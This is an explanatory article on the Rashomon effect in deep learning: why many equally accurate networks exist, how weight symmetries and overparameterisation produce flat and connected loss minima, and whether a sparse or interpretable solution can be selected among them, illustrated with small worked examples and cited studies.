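# Equally accurate solutions in deep networks and whether they can be chosen for sparsity, interpretability or other properties

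## What does it mean for two networks to be equally good?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers that encode an image or a sentence, multiplies and adds them in successive layers according to its weights, and outputs a prediction. A deep network is one with many layers. To train it, engineers collect examples with known answers (the training data) and adjust the weights until the predictions fit. They measure the misfit with a loss, a single number that is low when the predictions are good and rises as they get worse. The standard training method is gradient descent, which calculates how quickly the loss would change as each weight changes (the list of these rates is the gradient), adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats, often many thousands of times.

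Researchers often picture training as moving downhill on a loss landscape, where each possible setting of the weights is a place and the loss at that setting is the height of the ground. A minimum is a place from which no small step leads lower, and training usually stops near one. Engineers then check the network on test data, which are examples they kept out of training.

Training begins at random weights and takes the examples in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and a different seed leads to different final weights but often almost the same accuracy. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained the same 20-layer network 100 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and varied all the random choices from run to run. Test accuracy averaged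 86.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. Accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer one of these many networks over another, but perhaps we could choose by some other property, such as having few weights or being easy to understand.

### A network with two weights

A very small case shows most of what is at stake. Take a network with one input, x, and two internal units. The first unit passes x along unchanged and the second doubles it. The output is a times the first plus b times the second, so the network predicts (a + 2b)x. The right answer is always 2x. With squared error as the loss, and inputs scaled so that x² averages 1, the loss is

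L(a, b) = (a + 2b − 2)².

The loss is zero everywhere on the line a + 2b = 2, so every point on the line is a perfect solution and the loss landscape is a valley with a flat floor.

Gradient descent from (0, 0) converges to (0.4, 0.8). The gradient is 2(a + 2b − 2) times (1, 2), so b always moves twice as far as a. With a step size of 0.05, the weights go to (0.2, 0.4), then (0.3, 0.6), then (0.35, 0.7), halving the remaining error each time. The path approaches the valley at right angles, so it ends at the perfect solution nearest to its start. From (0, 0), that is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Starting at (1, 0) leads instead to (1.2, 0.4), which is also a perfect solution.

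| Solution (a, b) | Loss | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.8) | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Among the perfect solutions, (0.4, 0.8) has the smallest sum of squares, (0, 1) has the smallest sum of absolute values, and (0, 1) and (2, 0) tie for the fewest nonzero weights. A secondary criterion is a property, like these three, used to choose among models with equal loss. Different criteria can lead to different solutions, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squares, which doesn't meet the other two criteria.

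### The Rashomon set

In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named the phenomenon after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories. His simplest example was a regression that uses five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and usually many of them fit within 1% of the best but differ in which variables they indicate are important. He had also once trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights on simple three-dimensional data and found 32 distinct minima with about equal test error.

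The modern definition turns this into a set. In the notation of Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, a model f from a class of models F belongs to the Rashomon set if

L(f) ≤ L* + ε,

where L* is the lowest loss that any model in F achieves and ε is a tolerance. In the two-weight network L* is zero, and a tolerance of 0.01 admits every pair with a + 2b between 1.9 and 2.1, a thin strip around the line.

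*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) added a measure of size, the Rashomon ratio, which is the volume of the Rashomon set divided by the volume of the whole class. The ratio depends on the range allowed for the parameters, even when the task stays the same. If a and b can each range from 0 to 2, the strip fills about 5% of the available area. If they can range from −10 to 10, the strip only becomes longer, and its share falls to 0.5%.

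The definition thus depends on the class of models, as well as on the tolerance and the dataset. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a study of explanations in the analysis of street scenes, accepted every model with at least 95% of the best model's performance. All 100 of its boosted decision trees met this threshold, but only 32 of its 116 graph neural networks did. When there are multiple measures of performance, each can have its own tolerance, as in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026).

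For a deep network nobody can compute the set, or even L*, so researchers train a pool of networks and keep those close to the best one in the pool. They call these an empirical Rashomon set. Apicella and colleagues did this with tolerances from 0.001 to 0.03 in test accuracy. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the strictest tolerance is ten images, or 0.1 percentage points. That is smaller than the variation from the random choice of test images, which is about a third of a percentage point for a score near 86%. Their estimate of the share of near-best networks also depended on the size of the pool, and was typically off by 14 percentage points with 10 runs instead of 100.

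A pool can also miss solutions, however many runs it includes, because it contains only those the training method reaches. If every run of the two-weight network began at zero, the pool would hold 100 copies of (0.4, 0.8), and anyone who looked only at the pool would wrongly conclude that the task has a single solution and needs both weights.

### Equal by which standard?

The definition also depends on which data are used to compute the loss L. Semenova and colleagues define their main set by the loss on the training data. They also define a "true" set by the expected loss on all data the model could ever be given, which is closer to what people care about but can't be measured. Apicella and colleagues use accuracy on test data, a common practical compromise.

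Two networks can be equal by one of these standards and differ by another. A network can fit its training data perfectly and still do badly on the test data. Even on the same data, two networks can have the same accuracy but different losses, because accuracy only measures whether the top answer was right. The usual loss for classifiers is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right answer. It is 0.67 for a network that was 51% sure of the right answer and 0.01 for one that was 99% sure, though both answers are correct.

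For language models, a third standard is capability. Developers train such a model to predict text (pre-training), then use it for tasks like answering questions, often after a shorter round of training called fine-tuning. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested whether equal loss on text means equal ability at these tasks. They generated artificial text from known probability rules, so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. Some models came very close to that minimum and stayed there as training continued, yet their accuracy on later tasks kept rising.

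*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with a higher pre-training loss on ordinary text can do better after fine-tuning. The study trained versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, with a billion weights, changing only the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The default setting gave the lowest pre-training loss, 2.6088. A stronger setting gave 2.6208, but that model was noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. A Rashomon set with a tolerance of 0.01 would have excluded that model, because its loss was 0.012 above the lowest.

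*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) contains a similar case: a wide 64-layer model reached a clearly lower training loss than a narrow 256-layer one on the same 250 billion tokens (pieces of words), but scored slightly worse on tasks. The two models differ in shape, though, so this is weaker evidence about choices within one class. Loss and capability usually rise and fall together, as Han and colleagues also observed, but the differences of interest here are small, and small differences in loss are a less reliable guide to capability. Anyone claiming that a property can be gained without hurting performance therefore needs to specify how they measured performance.

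### Weights, predictions and internal computation

Two equally good networks can differ at three levels.

Two equally good networks can differ in their weights. This is the weakest kind of difference, and it may not affect the function at all. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. Semenova and colleagues' definition counts two different models separately even if they make identical predictions, but their second ratio, the pattern Rashomon ratio, counts them as one.

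Equally accurate networks can differ in their predictions. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of cases, because they may fail on different examples. Apicella and colleagues measure this disagreement with a metric known as ambiguity, the share of test examples on which at least two members of the set give different answers.

Two networks can also agree on every prediction but compute it differently. In the two-weight network, (2, 0) uses only the unit that passes x along, and (0, 1) uses only the unit that doubles it. Both output 2x, so no input can distinguish them. But removing the doubling unit makes (0, 1) output zero for every input and leaves the output of (2, 0) unchanged. Parikh gives a similar example from statistics, a regression on two inputs with a correlation of about 0.99. A model can rely on either input, or on a mixture of the two,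 with nearly the same error, but these choices imply quite different explanations of what drives the outcome.

The internal level is the hardest to observe in a real network. Apicella and colleagues approach it through attribution maps, which score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, and check whether two networks that give the same answer share their highest-scoring features. They warn that low overlap does not prove that the networks use different causal mechanisms. This caution seems right, because a score for an input feature leaves out the steps between input and output.

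We cannot tell from the number of good models at which level they differ. When Apicella and colleagues varied only the initial weights, they often obtained smaller Rashomon sets than when they varied only the order of the data, but the models in the smaller sets disagreed more in their predictions.

### The proposal, and three claims inside it

If many networks are equally good, we could choose one that has some further property. In *Beyond Sparsity*, an early statement of this idea, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) wrote that deep models often have multiple optima of similar accuracy, so one might hope to find a more interpretable model among them. They went on to train networks that a small decision tree can imitate. By 2026, *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* described this selection as an ordinary option, in which practitioners who have the set of similarly accurate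 models can choose from it by interpretability, fairness or robustness.

The proposal combines three claims: that a network with the wanted property exists in the set, that training can find it, and that choosing it does not reduce accuracy. The two-weight network shows that the first can be true without the second. If the wanted property is a single nonzero weight, the solution at (0, 1) has it and has zero loss, but gradient descent from (0, 0) never reaches that solution. To get there, it would have to start on one particular line through the plane, such as at (−0.5, 0), and a random start will practically never lie on that line.

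The usual remedy is to change what training minimises, from the loss alone to

loss + λ × penalty,

where the penalty is low for models with the wanted property and λ sets its strength. Take the sum of absolute values as the penalty. The minimum then sits at (0, 1 − λ/8), which for λ = 0.1 is (0, 0.9875). The unwanted weight is gone, but the other one is now slightly too small and the loss has risen from zero to about 0.0006. Here the repair is easy: hold a at zero, drop the penalty, and train b alone until it reaches 1. For a deep network there is no formula to consult, and if accuracy falls under a penalty, it may be unclear whether the penalty was clumsy or no equally accurate network with the property exists.

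Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues acknowledged in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) that they had "implicitly assumed" that an optimum both accurate and simple enough exists, and that in many domains there may be no such optimum. Semenova and colleagues treat whether a simple, accurate model exists and how to find it as separate problems. They point out that finding the best sparse model can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly.

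Breiman held that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. He gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and a forest of many trees an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the B reflects the limits of CART, the tree-building method that Breiman and his co-authors published in 1984, rather than of trees in general. On this reading, the B does not show that accuracy and simplicity conflict, because an accurate small tree may well have existed that CART could not find.

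Rudin also argues that the conflict disappears on noisy data in tables, such as medical or criminal-justice records, because the set of good models there is large and likely to include simple ones. She does not extend this argument to images and language, where the input nearly determines the right answer, the Rashomon effect may be weaker, and very complex networks dominate. Her argument therefore leaves the case of deep networks open.

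## Why do deep networks have so many good minima?

Some minima have different weights but compute the same function, so choosing among them doesn't change how the network behaves. Others compute different functions that agree on the training data, and only these offer a choice of behaviour. A large network usually has enormous numbers of both kinds, for different reasons.

### Copies of the same function

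Between its input and its output a network has hidden layers, made up of units that are also called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds them up, applies a fixed activation function to the sum, and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. A common activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network with one input and two ReLU neurons might compute

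f(x) = 3 ReLU(2x) + 4 ReLU(−x),

which is 6 for x = 1 and 4 for x = −1. Swapping the two neurons along with their weights only reorders the sum, which is called permutation symmetry. A layer of k neurons has k! orderings, so a layer of 512 has 512!, or about 10^1166, and each further hidden layer multiplies the number again.

ReLU neurons also have a rescaling symmetry. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the function unchanged. With c = 10, the first neuron above becomes 0.3 ReLU(20x), which still contributes 6 at x = 1. Since c can vary smoothly, each neuron adds a continuous curve of equivalent settings, whereas permutation adds separate copies.

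*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) collects the symmetries of other common designs. If a neuron uses the activation function tanh, flipping the signs of all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the attention heads within a layer can be swapped. Each head also has two weight matrices, the query and key matrices, that affect the output only through their product, so any invertible matrix can be inserted between them along with its inverse.

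These symmetries don't change the function, but they can change a secondary criterion that depends on the weights. Rescaling the first neuron by 10 raises the sum of squared weights from 30 to about 417. Permutation and rescaling don't change the number of nonzero weights, but the attention symmetry can reduce it slightly. For a head of size 64 in a model whose internal vectors have 768 entries, a suitable inserted matrix turns a 64-by-64 block of the query matrix into ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This makes 4,032 weights exactly zero, about 4% of the head's query and key weights, without changing any output.

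The activation function determines whether these symmetries account for all the copies. For tanh networks, Zhao and colleagues report proofs that, under known conditions, two networks with the same function differ only by permutations and sign flips. ReLU networks can have other hidden symmetries. For example, a ReLU neuron whose incoming weights are all zero always outputs zero whether its constant is 0 or −1, but no permutation or rescaling turns one version into the other.

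### More weights than the data can fix

Each training example imposes one equation on the weights, because the network's output for that input must equal the given answer. In the two-weight network of the previous section, a single example imposes a + 2b = 2, whose solutions form a line. Cooper (2018) proved the general version in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*. When a network has more weights than training examples, the settings that fit every example perfectly typically form a smooth surface whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of examples. With a million weights and 10,000 examples, the surface would have 990,000 dimensions. If each answer consists of ten numbers, each example imposes ten equations and 900,000 dimensions remain.

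The idea of the proof is that each equation alone confines the weights to a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space. Typically n such surfaces cross cleanly, and each crossing removes one more dimension. "Typically" means that if this dimension count fails for a dataset, an arbitrarily small change to the answers makes it hold. The theorem also requires distinct inputs, a loss such as squared error that is zero only at a perfect fit, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU because it has a corner at zero.

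Cooper shows that the surface is not empty for networks that use a smoothed version of ReLU and whose last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. A large dataset would require a very wide layer to meet this condition, but the condition is only sufficient, so narrower networks may also fit their data perfectly.

The theorem also gives the number of directions in which the loss is flat at a perfect fit. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the loss's curvature, has n positive eigenvalues and d − n zero eigenvalues. In the example with one output, the loss curves upward in 10,000 directions and is flat, to second order, in the other 990,000. This agrees with earlier measurements on trained networks, in which most eigenvalues were close to zero.

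Moving along this surface usually changes the function. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (Yang, Arora and Bachmann, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Its network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and nine adjustable numbers. From four training examples, it learns the logical operation XOR, whose answer is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Its activation function, the sigmoid, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The paper lists several sets of weights that solve the task, and the table shows the outputs of the first two, calculated from the published weights. The last row is an input not used in training.

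| Inputs | Right answer | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | none | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The two networks give the same answers on every training example but opposite answers halfway between them, and no symmetry turns one network into the other. Their hidden neurons also respond to different inputs. In the first network, one hidden neuron is active only when both inputs are 0, and the other is active unless both are 1. In the second, each hidden neuron detects one of the two cases whose answer is 1.

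A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so this network can never have zero loss, and Yang and colleagues observed the weights still drifting long after the loss had become tiny. But if we take the first network's outputs on the four examples as the targets, Cooper's count applies and gives 9 − 4 = 5 dimensions of solutions. Sigmoid neurons have no rescaling symmetry, so moving in any of these five directions changes the output for some input outside the four examples. In a ReLU network, one dimension per hidden neuron only rescales weights, without changing the function. That might be a few thousand dimensions in a network with a million weights, and moving along most of the remaining 990,000 would still change the function.

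*Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) notes, however, that when a network has many spare weights, most of the solutions that fit the training data perfectly do badly on new data. Cooper's theorem does not give the size of the much smaller set of solutions that also do well on test data.

### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Extra neurons also create flat directions in a way that does not depend on the number of examples. Any neuron can be replaced by two that have the same incoming weights as the original and split its outgoing weights into fractions α and 1 − α. Their contributions to the next layer add up to the original's, so the wider network computes the same function for every α. One point in the narrow network's landscape therefore becomes a line in the wider network's.

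Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that splitting also preserves critical points, where the gradient is zero. The loss landscape of a wide network thus contains a version of every critical point of every narrower network of the same depth, whatever the data. A narrow network that fits the data perfectly still does so after splitting. If the network is stuck at an imperfect minimum, splitting may let it improve. In one of their tests, splitting a neuron turned a minimum of a two-neuron network into a saddle point, from which some directions lead downhill.

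Training can bring a network close to these embedded points. Zhang and colleagues trained a layer of 400 ReLU neurons on 1,000 handwritten digits, starting from small weights, and examined it on a plateau where the loss had almost stopped falling. Apart from those with very small weights, the neurons fell into 58 groups, each with nearly parallel incoming weights. They kept one neuron from each group and trained the reduced network briefly until it stalled at the same loss. Its predictions matched the original network's on about 98.5% of 10,000 test digits. The plateau was a pause during training, so this result does not show that finished networks are as compressible.

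*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) shows how much freedom splitting adds. It starts with the narrowest network that can fit a task perfectly and assumes that its solution is unique apart from the order of the neurons. If that network has three hidden neurons, it has 3! = 6 separate solutions. With a fourth neuron, there are 60 flat pieces, each containing infinitely many solutions, and they join into one connected set. In 36 of the pieces two neurons share the same incoming weights, and in the other 24 one neuron has zero outgoing weight, so its incoming weights can be anything.

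All of these solutions compute the same function. Şimşek and colleagues proved that there are no others if the data cover every possible input and the activation function meets a technical condition. They also trained 50 ten-neuron networks on data generated by a four-neuron network. All 50 reached a loss below 10^−16, and each of their 500 hidden neurons was either a copy of one of the original four or part of a group whose outgoing weights cancelled out.

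This result is compatible with Cooper's. Spare weights always give a network more ways to represent the same function, but they allow different functions only as long as the data don't determine the output for some inputs.

### Which causes disappear with more data?

Parikh sorts the causes of the Rashomon effect into statistical, structural and procedural ones.

The statistical causes are small samples and noise. Even if one model is the best, a limited sample cannot distinguish it from others that are almost as good. The gap between a model's measured loss and its true loss shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data roughly halves the smallest difference between models that the sample can reveal. Models that appear equally good for these reasons compute different functions, and the effect of both causes disappears as the data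 grow without limit.

Parikh's structural causes persist however much data of the same kind one collects. The symmetries fall under one of these causes, non-convexity, which means that the loss landscape is not a single bowl. Calling the cause structural is right for copies of the same function, but not for the different functions on Cooper's surface. Each new example removes a dimension from that surface, and when there are more examples than weights, a perfect fit typically no longer exists. With unlimited data, the choice of function remains open only for inputs that the data never cover, such as photographs taken at night when all the training photographs were taken by day.

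The other structural cause is unrecorded variables, or causal relations that cannot be determined from the recorded ones. Suppose X affects Y and Y affects Z. The data could look exactly the same if Y affected both X and Z. A network that predicts Z from X and Y could have the same weights and make the same predictions in both cases, but changing X would change Z only in the first. The same predictions can therefore have different implications about the world, and only an experiment, new measurements or an added assumption can decide between them.

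Procedural causes come from how people train and select models, such as random starting weights, the order of the examples, stopping early and limited computing time. They determine which of the available solutions a training run reaches, so different runs can produce different functions. More data won't necessarily remove these causes, though Parikh thinks better algorithms could in principle. Restrictions on the class of models are also procedural. If a restriction excludes the best model, several approximations to it may be about equally good. For example, when a penalty forces a model to use few variables, which of several correlated variables it ends up using may be more or less arbitrary. In a real application all these causes act at once, and Parikh concedes that it is hard to attribute the differences among trained models to any one of them.

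### Why are most of the minima good?

By the early 2010s, researchers had noticed that large networks trained from different starting points nearly always performed about equally well, even though a loss landscape could have countless minima of which only a few are good. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014), Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues tried to explain this using the physics of spin glasses, which are models of magnets whose atoms are irregularly aligned.

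Their argument begins by writing a ReLU network's output as a sum over all paths from input to output. Each path contributes its input value times the weights along it if every neuron on the path is active, and nothing otherwise. They then assume that the input values on different paths are independent random numbers, that paths switch on at random regardless of the input, that most weights are redundant, that the remaining distinct weights are spread evenly over the network, and that the sum of squared weights is fixed. Under these assumptions, the loss has the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, whose critical points mathematicians had already worked out. In a large system, practically all local minima lie in a narrow band just above the lowest value. Above that band, almost all critical points are saddle points with many downward directions.

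Experiments were consistent with this. Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with a single hidden layer of 25 to 500 neurons on scaled-down images of digits. The test losses varied less as the networks grew. The correlation between training loss and test loss also fell, from 0.76 with 25 neurons to 0.41 with 500, so finding the lowest training loss was less useful in the larger networks.

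The theory itself was weaker, and its authors called the assumptions "possibly unrealistic". In a real network, the same input value feeds many paths, and the input determines which neurons are active. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) pointed out that the simplifications also remove the correct outputs from the loss, so the landscape would be the same whatever the network was supposed to learn. It also proved, without such assumptions, that every local minimum is a global one in deep linear networks trained with squared error, but these networks have no activation function and can only compute linear functions.

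The result does not carry over to ordinary networks. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) showed in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* how to construct bad minima for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output, on almost any real dataset. They chose weights so that every hidden neuron receives a positive sum for every training example. ReLU then changes nothing, so the network acts as a linear model, which they set to the best linear fit. A small change of weights leaves all the sums positive, so the network stays linear and cannot improve, although a larger change would give a lower loss. Rescaling the weights gives infinitely many such minima. Ding, Li and Sun (2019) proved in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* that bad minima can exist however wide the network is. Parikh credits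 Cooper with a proof that all local minima are global in networks with enough spare weights, but Cooper's theorem concerns only the set of perfect fits, and these counterexamples rule out the broader claim.

According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), later theorists mostly stopped trying to derive networks from spin glasses but kept using spin glasses as a simplified setting for studying gradient descent. In their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), Huang and Deng still describe the original assumptions as unverified for practical networks.

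Bad minima exist, but training may rarely reach them. Şimşek and colleagues tested this on data from another four-neuron network, with 50 random starts for each width. Training reached a perfect solution from only some of the starts with five neurons, but from all of them with 45. They explain this by counting the flat pieces that symmetry creates. With only a few spare neurons, pieces made up of saddle points and other imperfect critical points far outnumber those made up of perfect solutions. With many spare neurons, the ratio reverses. The count leaves out any critical points that do not come from symmetry, and the number of pieces of each kind is weak evidence of how likely training is to reach that kind, so this explanation of why width helps is plausible but unproven.

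## Are the minima separate valleys or one connected region?

A surface of solutions can have 990,000 dimensions and still consist of separate pieces. If the good networks form one connected region, an engineer could gradually change a trained network into a preferable one without losing good performance along the way. If they lie in separate valleys, the engineer would have to pass through networks that perform badly or train again from the start.

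Researchers measure the separation with the loss barrier. The simplest path between two networks is a straight line in weight space, along which every weight changes at a constant rate from its value in the first network to its value in the second. If the networks have weights θ_A and θ_B and about the same loss, the barrier on this line is

max L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)),

where λ runs from 0 to 1. It is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of the two ends.

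Even two networks that compute the same function can have a high loss barrier between them. One such pair is the earlier example, f(x) = 3 ReLU(2x) + 4 ReLU(−x), and the copy with its two neurons swapped. Halfway between them, both neurons have an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 3.5, so the output is 3.5 instead of 6 at x = 1, and 0 instead of 4 at x = −1. The mean squared error on these two inputs is zero for both networks but reaches about 11.6 on the straight line between them.

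A curved path cannot avoid this barrier. The first neuron's incoming weight must go from 2 to −1, so it passes through zero, where only the other neuron is active. That neuron can respond to positive or negative inputs, but not both, so one of the two outputs is zero and the loss is at least 8.

A third neuron removes the barrier, because neurons with the same incoming weight can split their total outgoing weight in any proportion, and a neuron with zero outgoing weight can take any incoming weight. The function stays the same throughout these changes. The table gives each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights after each stage.

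| Stage | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 3 | −1, 4 | −1, 0 |
| Neuron 3 takes over from neuron 2 | 2, 3 | −1, 0 | −1, 4 |
| Neuron 2 takes over from neuron 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 3 | −1, 4 |
| Neuron 1 takes over from neuron 3 | −1, 4 | 2, 3 | −1, 0 |

### Curved paths between trained networks

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, trained ten large networks of each design from different random weights. They then searched for low-loss paths between them with AutoNEB (automated nudged elastic band), a method from molecular physics, and explained what they found with a similar argument about a spare neuron.

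AutoNEB represents a path as a chain of networks, called pivots, starting on the straight line between the two trained networks. At each step, it calculates the loss gradient at every pivot, discards the part that points along the chain, and moves the pivot downhill in the remaining directions, while keeping the pivots evenly spaced. If it kept that part of the gradient, the pivots would slide towards the two ends and leave the highest stretch poorly sampled. After 1,000 or 2,000 steps, it measures the loss between neighbouring pivots and inserts new ones where the loss rises well above a straight-line estimate. Draxler and colleagues ran 14 such cycles per path, which took about as much computing as training the network once. If a path still crossed a high ridge, they tried a detour through another trained network.

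The table gives some of their results. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. ResNets and DenseNets are deep image networks with connections that skip layers.

| Network and data | Training loss at the ends | Highest training loss on the path | Test error at the ends | Highest test error on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small one-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
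| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |

These barriers are above zero but low compared with the loss of an untrained network, which is 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100. Whether a path stays inside the Rashomon set depends on the tolerance. All four paths would stay inside with the loosest tolerance that Apicella and colleagues used, 3 percentage points of accuracy, but none would with the strictest, 0.1 points. However, AutoNEB gives only an upper limit on the barrier, so lower paths may exist.

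Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, independently found such paths with a simpler method. They drew a path with a single bend between two trained networks. At each step they picked a random point on the path, calculated the loss of the network there, and moved the bend slightly to reduce it. For VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, test error on CIFAR-10 reached 90% on the straight line between the two networks, which is no better than guessing. On a smooth curve with one adjustable point, it never exceeded 7.01%, the error of the worse of the two trained networks. For a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, error rose along the path from 24.4% to 26.1%. They called the existence of such paths mode connectivity.

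Constant accuracy along a path between two minima would be weak evidence that they belong to one connected region of low loss. Garipov and colleagues point out that in a ReLU network without normalisation, one can shrink all the weights towards zero so that the outputs shrink but keep their ranking. Any two such networks are therefore connected by a path on which accuracy drops only at zero itself, though the loss rises substantially. On the curves that Garipov and colleagues found, the loss stays low and the networks behave differently from one another. When they averaged the predictions of 50 networks along one curve, the error on CIFAR-100 was 21.0%, compared with 22.0% when they averaged only the two ends.

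In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) looked beyond paths and found multidimensional low-loss regions that connect many independently trained networks.

The proofs cover much simpler networks. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) shows that in a family of linear networks, the perfect solutions fall into separate pieces that become connected if reordering the neurons is allowed. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026) shows that in networks with n inputs, one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and limits on the weights, the barrier between near-optimal solutions shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/(n+1)). For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, n is 784, and halving this bound would take about 10^236 times as many neurons. The bound therefore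 can't explain why barriers are so low in networks of ordinary size.

### Straight paths and shared early training

Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier on the straight line between them is about zero. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested when this happens. They trained a network for a number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different order of examples and different random alterations of the images. They then measured how much the error rose along the line between the finished copies, and counted a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier.

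When the copies shared only their initial weights, the error rose to the level of random guessing for every network except a small one trained on handwritten digits. But a short period of shared training removed the barrier. This took 2,000 of 63,000 steps (3% of training) for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and 20% of training for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs.

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart. To rule this out as the explanation, Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments but trained the copies for the full number of steps after the split, and got the same result. On ImageNet, the finding holds for test error. When measured by training error, however, ResNet-50 needed a longer shared period, and Inception-v3 still had a barrier at the latest split they tried.

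After this early period, changing the order of the examples changes which solution training reaches, but only within one linear valley. Reaching a different linear valley by varying the random choices would require varying them early.

### Does reordering the neurons remove the barriers?

Copies that share their early training probably also share the order of their neurons, but nothing gives independently trained networks the same order. That difference may be all that separates them. *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) conjectures that, in a sufficiently wide network, one can reorder the neurons of most solutions that gradient descent finds so that no barriers remain on the straight lines between them.

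*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes the claim that reordering can put all the networks in one valley from the weaker claim that, for every pair of networks, some reordering removes the barrier between them. The weaker claim doesn't imply the stronger one, because if we reorder networks B and C to fit network A, there could still be a barrier between B and C.

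Entezari and colleagues supported the conjecture by showing that the barriers between independently trained networks look like those between a network and randomly reordered copies of itself. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, object that the barriers would also look alike if the networks differed in more than order and every pair had a barrier. Finding reorderings that remove the barriers would be better evidence, so they devised ways to do this.

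Their fastest method, weight matching, reorders one network's neurons so that its weights are as close as possible to the other's. This is the same as maximising the sum of the products of corresponding weights. Take the two-neuron network with incoming weights (2, −1) and outgoing weights (3, 4), and suppose a second run ended at (−1.1, 1.9) and (3.8, 3.1). The sum of products is 19.7 in the original order and 29.4 if we swap the second network's neurons, so the method swaps them. The average of the two networks then outputs 5.95 at x = 1 and 4.10 at x = −1, close to the right answers of 6 and 4. Without the swap, the average would output 3.13 and 0.

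In a deeper network, reordering the units in one layer changes which order is best for the next. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best order for all layers together is NP-hard. Their algorithm instead finds the exact best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, then moves to another layer, and repeats this until no order changes. It needs no data and takes seconds to a few minutes.

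Weight matching removed the barrier between networks with three layers of 512 neurons trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a barrier remained between ResNet-20s of normal width, but not between versions 32 times as wide. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the best reorderings reduced the barrier by 67%. The method also failed on networks early in training and with some learning rates (step sizes). Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two solutions to a small artificial task that no reordering can connect, so the conjecture can hold only for the good solutions that training tends to find.

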